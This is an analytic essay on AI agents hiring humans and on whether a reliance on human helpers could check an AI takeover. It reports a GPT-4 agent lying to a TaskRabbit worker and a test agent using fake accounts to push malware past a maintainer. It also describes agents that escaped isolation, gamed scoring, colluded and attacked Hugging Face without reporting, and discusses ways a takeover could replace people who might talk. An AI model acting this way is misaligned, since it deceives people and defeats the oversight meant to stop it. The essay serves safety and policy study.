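An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. RentAHuman is a website where these agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count. The jobs include checking that a shop's address exists and watering a tree that looks dry.

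Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job postings visible on the site on 20 February 2026. An account code on each posting showed how it had been submitted. People using the ordinary web page had posted 204. The other 99, about a third, came through channels built for software: 52 through a programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs.

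Those 99 jobs were not necessarily posted by AI systems acting alone, since a person can write a script that uses the programming interface or supervise an AI agent that posts a job. Conversely, some of the 204 may have been automatic, because software can operate a web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. The median gap between consecutive postings was under four minutes in the software channels and about 34 minutes on the web page. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude".

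These signs show that software sent many of the postings, but not who decided to send them. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. Certain postings told workers to submit their results to an address that refers to whatever computer it is used on, so a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the answer to their own machine. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as a sign of an automated system collecting answers, but it may equally be a sign of a system that did not work.

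The workers, too, could not tell what kind of employer wanted the work. The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Each worker saw a description of one task and nothing about its wider purpose.

### What the postings asked for

Two coders separately judged whether each posting was relevant to security, and disagreed on 24 of the 303. They sorted the abuse into six categories: account fraud, impersonation, information gathering, fake social-media engagement, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. The median pay across all postings was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of around a million dollars. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the median for the abusive postings, but the medians for the six categories range from $1 to $60, and four of them are below $15.

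Some of the paper's other figures contradict one another.

| Subject | Figure in one place | Figure in another |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from workers | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| Jobs filled | 97.4% of postings wholly or partly filled | 295 of 12,049 places filled, or 2.4% |
| Abusive postings | 35 across the six categories | 51 in the test of screening rules |

The 97.4% seems to come from dividing the 295 places filled by the 303 postings, even though one posting could offer hundreds of places. The paper's table of outcomes lists more than half of the postings as still open and only nine as partly filled. Another table gives the share of places filled as only 0.8%. On any of these figures, there were at least a hundred applications for every place filled.

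The preprint, by two independent researchers, describes a single day's listings on a site about two weeks old. More than half of the postings dated from the launch week, when many people were probably trying the site out. The preprint is good evidence that software can post jobs for people and that many people will apply, but weak evidence that AI systems can get work done this way. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 recorded no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a social-media job, did what it asked and sent proof, but the employer neither accepted the application nor paid. The *Ars Technica* reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing.

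Judging a task without knowing its purpose was also hard for the researchers. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a posting in which an AI agent asked someone to bring a drink to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Both coders marked it as relevant to security, and the paper presents it as a physical delivery that no human appeared to have reviewed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes more of what seems to be the same posting, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him". The drink was a cold Pepsi, and the recipient was the agent's own user. The longer quotation reads more like a stunt than a threat. A worker who sees only a line or two can also misjudge whether a task is harmful.

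### Who could notice

Anyone who viewed a posting could also report it, and the median posting had 695 views. If each viewer independently had a one in a thousand chance of reporting a suspicious posting, one with 695 views would have a 50% chance of going unreported. If the chance of each viewer reporting it were one in ten thousand, that figure would be 93%. These reporting rates are invented, and some people probably viewed the same posting more than once, but the example shows that a public advertisement reaches many more people than the planner needs, whereas a planner who recruits in private can choose whom to ask.

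The study does not show whether anyone reported a posting. It found that openly fraudulent postings stayed up for as long as their posters wanted, which could mean that nobody complained or that the site ignored complaints. Abusive postings also attracted applicants. The five for which the paper gives figures drew 87, 79, 72, 35 and 8 applications, compared with a median of 29 for all postings. These five are a small and possibly unrepresentative selection, and, as in the experiments with crowd workers, willingness to take a job is weak evidence of willingness to report it.

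Dividing work among strangers on one website keeps each of them uninformed but puts the whole record in one place. An outsider who compares twenty tasks may work out what they have in common. Mehta and Deshkumar obtained all 303 postings without a password. They could see which jobs came from the same account, whatever name it used, and found 55 groups of postings with nearly identical titles. The company that runs the site can see more, including who applied. Payments also leave a trail, since they go through ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to JURIST.

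Seven simple screening rules, based mainly on keywords and on combinations of price and number of places, flagged 52 of the postings. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 of these as abusive and one as harmless. This probably overstates how well such rules would work in practice, because they wrote the rules after labelling the postings and tested them on the same postings. They also accept that a more careful poster could avoid the rules. Still, exposure depended less on what the workers knew than on whether anyone with the power to remove a posting was looking. Much of the abuse in these first two weeks was undisguised, and a site could have found it with little effort.

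### The CAPTCHA episode

The best-known story of an AI system hiring a person predates RentAHuman. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and that it had a vision impairment. Vice noted at the time that OpenAI had published only a broad outline of the test, and many people took the story to mean that the model had thought of hiring someone by itself.

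GPT-4 was acting on instructions and with researchers' help. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, ran the test to check whether the model could copy itself and survive without human help. According to the Center's published record, the prompt gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit account and included the instruction "Your task is to hire a human". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher clicked the links, typed the messages and sometimes nudged the model when it got stuck. The researchers also supplied a debit card with $250 on it, according to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical blog post based on the Center's files.

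However, Dharna and colleagues confirm that the model itself came up with the lie about a vision impairment. In reasoning hidden from the worker, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The Center concluded that GPT-4 was too unreliable to copy itself and survive unaided. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the model could plan and run a project through other people, but fair evidence that it could overcome one person's doubt.

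The worker noticed something odd and raised it with his employer, the one party with a reason to mislead him. According to the blog post, the question did not come up in GPT-4's first exchange with a worker, which was about registering an account. In both exchanges, the worker had little information to judge by, since the work was routine and a few short messages could not show whether the person at the other end had poor eyesight.

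### A maintainer who refused

Three years later, an AI agent sought help from people without anyone telling it to. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

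In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project, whose code anyone may read and help improve. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers and invented several people to pressure one of them. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that one fake account claimed to have checked the code and found it safe, and another thanked the first for its independent review. The episode lasted 34.5 hours.

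Meanwhile, a member of the public had become suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. This person publicly identified the code as malware, as The Record describes. The agent then altered its earlier work, claimed the malicious part was an accident and arranged more fake endorsements. The maintainer still refused the change.

The agent tried to use the maintainer as an unwitting helper who would approve the code without knowing its purpose. It failed because he could see from the code itself that it was harmful, even without knowing about the test or the agent's goal. The TaskRabbit worker had nothing comparable to inspect. Hiding a purpose is easier when the task reveals little, and harder when the helper's job is to check what he is given.

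The maintainer and the member of the public could protect the project, but they had no way of knowing who was running the agent and did not stop it. It went on to consider returning under another identity. AISI ended the episode on 28 July, after its own security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, not on any technical barrier. It also warns against reading too much into a few events in unusual conditions. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means, and it is unclear how far they believed that the people they were deceiving were real. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, but this is not a rate of misconduct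 because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

### When ignorance is a defence

Whether an unwitting helper is guilty of a crime depends mainly on what the helper knew. Krook explains that most serious offences in UK law require both an act and a guilty state of mind. Someone who performs the act without that state of mind because another person has used them is an "innocent agent", and the law treats the person who used them as the one who committed the crime.

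In an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. She did not know about the poison, and the court convicted her husband of the murder. A mistaken belief can have the same effect as ignorance. If the women in Kuala Lumpur truly thought they were taking part in a prank, they would have been innocent agents in this sense, although Malaysian law governed their case and no court ruled on the point.

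To convict someone of helping with another person's crime, the prosecution must show that the helper knew at least "the essential matters" that made it a crime, in the words of a judgment that Krook quotes. Someone who suspects a crime and deliberately asks no questions may still be guilty through wilful ignorance. Not knowing the purpose of a task therefore protects helpers less as their suspicions grow, although it is hard to say exactly when the protection ends.

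Innocent agency normally shifts the blame to whoever gave the orders, but if an AI gave them, there may be nobody to blame. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot have a guilty mind or a criminal record. Its user may have asked for something lawful, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. He considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds that the party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations, where a user deliberately sets an AI agent to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on facts such as knowledge or negligence. These counts do not show how often each situation would arise.

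If the user is anonymous, the hired worker may be the only person the police can identify. Krook suggests that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. Similarly, in the sabotage cases, the people who did the work went to prison while those who commissioned it remained abroad. But the worker may also hold the best evidence, because the agent's messages to the worker could show what the user asked for and where the agent departed from those instructions, even if nobody can find the user's conversation with the agent.

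### Suspicion and the incentive to report

Krook does not discuss whether these rules would lead workers to report what they suspect, but some consequences seem to follow. The table's middle column is based mostly on his account, and the last column is inferred from it.

| The helper's state of mind | Likely legal position | Reason to report |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects nothing | Not liable, as an innocent agent | None, because there is nothing to report |
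| Becomes suspicious and stops | Probably not liable | Strong, because a prompt report is evidence of good faith |
| Is suspicious but carries on without asking | Possibly liable through wilful ignorance | Weaker, because a report may reveal the helper's own offence |
| Knows the essential facts and carries on | Liable for helping | Similar to that of any witting participant |

The best time to report is soon after suspicion begins. A helper who waits has more to explain, and may end up with the same reason to stay silent as the people who knew from the start. In short jobs, the helper's suspicion is less likely to matter to the planner, since it may not begin until the work is finished and paid for.

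A worker may realize only afterwards what a job was for. Suppose that if he says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the police will trace the job to him and prosecute. If he reports it and the law protects people who acted in ignorance, the chance of prosecution might be 5%, so reporting is safer even if he is offered no reward and feels no guilt. But if the law punished helpers regardless of what they had known, reporting might raise the chance to 50%, and a worker who cared only about his own safety would keep quiet. These percentages are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

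That is a problem for one of Krook's proposals, which would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. They could then be guilty without intending or knowing of the crime. He also thinks courts may develop a duty for workers to take reasonable care, such as by checking before they accept a huge transfer of money from an AI agent. Both rules would give people a reason to refuse suspicious work, which would make it harder for a planner to recruit. But strict liability would also give people who had already done the work a reason to hide it. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting anyone who reports promptly, much as leniency programmes protect cartel members who confess.

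Any such incentive works only on people who know whom to tell. In February 2026, an uneasy worker on RentAHuman could have complained to the site, but Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that it was moderating its postings. The worker could also have gone to the police, but with only a one-line task description and a display name that the poster could change at will, and without knowing whether the poster was a person.

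## The argument over AI takeover through human helpers

Getting a stranger to run an errand is a long way from an AI takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people who control them, gain power that everyone else cannot take back. A sceptic can argue that this difference in scale is itself a protection. The argument has four premises:

- A takeover needs physical work and local knowledge.
- An AI system could get these only by involving many people who know what the work is for.
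- When many people know of a secret effort, someone exposes it.
- Exposure comes early enough for others to stop the effort.

Some writers who take the danger seriously accept parts of this. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". This reliance spreads power among soldiers, officials and workers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose using the large workforce behind advanced AI to catch governments that break an agreement.

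The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. The argument's failure would show that the need for human helpers would not reliably prevent a takeover, but not that a takeover would succeed.

### Replacing people with AI systems

Davidson and his colleagues think that advanced AI could do the work instead of people. They worry mainly about a head of state, military official or company executive using AI to seize power. A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could build AI workers to obey one person. An executive could have such workers give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty without any other human knowing. AI workers could also develop weapons without human staff "who might whistleblow". This removes both witting participants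 and unwitting helpers from the hazard sum. An AI system acting for itself would gain much the same advantage.

The systems they have in mind surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. They cite a rough estimate that puts the running cost of a humanoid robot at $18 an hour, possibly falling below $1. They acknowledge that building robots that can match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

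An AI system that replaces people also loses access to what they know. Suppose it took over a power station from a crew who could hear when a pump was about to fail. The system would have the manuals and sensor readings, but nobody would have written down what a failing pump sounds like. Polanyi described this kind of knowledge as tacit, and the system could no longer ask the crew about it after dismissing them.

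That answer is strongest against a sudden replacement. AI systems that had worked beside the crew for five years could have learned much of what the crew knew, without secrecy, because the work was lawful. However, outsiders can easily see a gradual replacement. In one scenario in the Forethought report, a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put his directives first. The media protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead. Everyone knows about the replacement, so the outcome depends on whether anyone can stop it.

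AI workers also might not stay silent. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems, and audit their models for such loyalties. If these measures worked, AI systems that replaced a thousand people could still object, as those people might have.

### Helpers who do not know the purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They expect that such a system could act through people, for instance by paying them, and those people would not have to know what the work was for. The system could then use many people without many of them being able to reveal the plan.

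Past whistleblowing cases give this reply some support. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of those sampled worked for the organization concerned, at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and between 20% and 33% had been complicit in it. Few of these disclosures came from someone who had seen only a fragment. But the sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Other people who reported a fragment may have failed to convince anyone, and some of those in the sample may have started with a fragment and worked out the rest, as Machiavelli's Milichus did.

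The sceptic can answer that experts cannot correct a plan they do not know. An AI planner would face the same difficulty as the officers at Oak Ridge whenever its plan had a flaw it had not foreseen.

How serious this would be depends on the type of work and on what the planner could notice for itself. An AI system with expert knowledge of many fields might spot a danger, as Segrè did, if it could observe the work directly, and it would then need fewer corrections from its helpers. It would still depend on them to report what they felt or smelled, and it could miss things they did not think worth mentioning. The helpers' ignorance could do serious harm to a plan to build a new kind of factory, but would matter little for deliveries and routine repairs.

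### Persuasion and open recruitment

An AI system might instead tell people its purpose and persuade them to help. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. If the same skill worked for recruitment, a planner could recruit the same number of people with fewer approaches, each of which would risk exposure.

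But a donor makes one decision, breaks no law and has nothing to hide, whereas a witting participant has to keep choosing silence, sometimes for years, and may have second thoughts or talk to friends who object. Suppose an AI system recruits 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of changing their mind and reporting it within a year. The chance that all 50 stay silent for the year is 8%. If each person's chance of reporting is only 0.5%, the chance that all stay silent is 78%. A study of donations cannot show which rate is more realistic. The system could keep talking to its recruits, which few human organizers would have time to do, but every conversation would add to the evidence that investigators could find.

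A company or political movement could also recruit openly, hiring thousands of people for lawful or popular work. If it hides nothing, adding people doesn't raise the risk of a leak, but opponents have time to see what is happening and organize against it. If it recruits openly for one aim while hiding another, most of its recruits are unwitting helpers, and anyone who discovers the real aim could report it.

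### Efforts that finish quickly

Even if somebody exposes the effort, they may do so too late to stop it. In 19 of Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date. It lasted a median of about three years, and eight years or more in about a quarter of these cases. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and half of all first reports went to someone inside the organization. Reports at that pace would not stop an effort that took a few weeks. The sample also leaves out wrongdoing that nobody exposed, so it probably makes exposure look quicker than it is.

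An AI-run effort could be much faster than these. Davidson and his colleagues expect that an advanced system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. They also point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the final step may not need many people.

However, fast thinking does not make physical work equally fast. Checkhov would measure his sapphire for days, and thinking faster would not have made the crystal stop vibrating sooner. A short effort gives the planner few chances to find mistakes, especially if the helpers do not know enough to point them out. It works best when the plan requires little learning, or when the planner has already learned what is needed openly, for another purpose.

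The replies to the sceptic therefore cannot all be combined in one plan. A short effort leaves no time to replace people gradually over years, and keeping helpers uninformed tends to slow the work. But a takeover needs only one plan that works, so the sceptic has to show that every plan would fail.

### Seven hundred agents and no report

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on whether AI participants would refuse or report. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls designed to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

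OpenAI let three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's systems. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way because of an unintended flaw in the test. They were trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

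Most of the 500 agents that did not join were probably no longer active, or not yet active, when the attack peaked, so these totals do not show that 500 agents refused. Of the 533 agents that were on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

A few agents objected. One called the attack malicious and took no part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). More often, agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

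None of the agents reported the problem to a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some of these treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some instead raised the problem on the message board, which other participants read.

The search relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It may have missed some objections, so the count of one refusal is not reliable.

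People found out in other ways, and had several earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to agents using a board but decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared system. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and erased the messages, then let testing resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up new boards.

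The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Many of the agents stopped running early the next day, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

All of this was detection by outsiders, and it counts against the premise that exposure comes in time. People who could have stopped the agents knew about the message boards before the attack but did not think them serious enough to end the tests. The agents had not even tried very hard to hide from people, and when they did conceal things, they were mostly trying to fool automated checks.

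### Copies of the same participant

The incident supports the idea that AI systems could replace people who might talk. If 700 people had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none of them would report it would have been below 0.1%. The agents stayed silent even though many had recognized that the attack was wrong or outside their task, and nobody had paid or threatened them.

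However, the 700 agents' decisions were not independent, since about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the average chance that an agent reports is 0.1%. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all 700 stay silent is 50%. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the model never reports anything, and a 10% chance that each of its copies has a 1% chance of reporting. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that all 700 stay silent is now 90%. This dependence could also work against a planner, since a model that developers had trained to report might produce hundreds of reports at once.

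The circumstances also made silence more likely. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the agents had no user to tell. One researcher told the investigators that training to collaborate with other agents might explain why they followed one another's requests. Other models might behave differently if they had a clear way to reach a person. The incident is therefore evidence that AI participants can stay silent, but weaker evidence of how often they would.

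The agents also left a much fuller record than people who kept quiet would have. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the transcripts preserved most of their reasoning. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but the cases METR found were small tests. An AI workforce may therefore reduce the risk that a participant talks, while leaving more evidence for investigators to find.

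The attack did not test human helpers, because no person had to decide whether to join 700 others or keep their secret, and the proposal to email a stranger was never carried out. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's tests is more relevant, but he was turning down a single request from a stranger. Nobody has yet observed how people behave after working for months or years on an AI system's secret effort.

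### Agreements that rely on insiders

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to check whether others were cheating, and some planners of such agreements expect insiders to help. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking. Three rely on features built into AI chips or on devices attached to the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

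The methods that rely on people could start sooner because they need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three methods that rely on people unclear. Whistleblowing "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices", and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie.

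The leak rates from earlier cases show how much both factors matter. The table gives the chance that a participant exposes a covert AI project within three years. The last column uses the corporate fraud rate, assuming that five employees in each company knew about the fraud.

| People who know | PRISM rate | FBI rate | Corporate fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | 4% | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 31% | 95% |
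| 5,000 | 6% | 97% | above 99.9% |

These figures are illustrations, because the rates come from American scandals and a government could watch the staff of a secret laboratory more closely and punish them more severely. Even in Beri and Baker's mostly American sample, between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, protection and anonymous reporting. Money played a part in 27% of their cases, although rewards were rarely available, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have some moral motive.

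A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, so it covers people who may have seen only part of a project. Credible information about dangerous AI work can lead to an inspection of a suspected site. A supplier who received an odd order would not need to prove what it was for, because inspectors could investigate. Dividing the work among helpers would then do less to protect a planner from exposure.

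A covert project can be held back by a lack of computing power as well as by insider leaks. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence, and its creators call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, explain that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and check. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. In one branch of the scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, when the world has about 200 million.

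On this view, a covert project could escape detection for some time and still fall behind. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects and differing intuitions within the team behind the scenario.

Checks that rely on staff would also become weaker if AI systems took over more of the research. At the FBI rate in the table, cutting the number of people who know from 500 to 50 lowers the chance of exposure by staff from 31% to 4%. The project would still need chips, buildings and electricity, and their suppliers could notice something odd.
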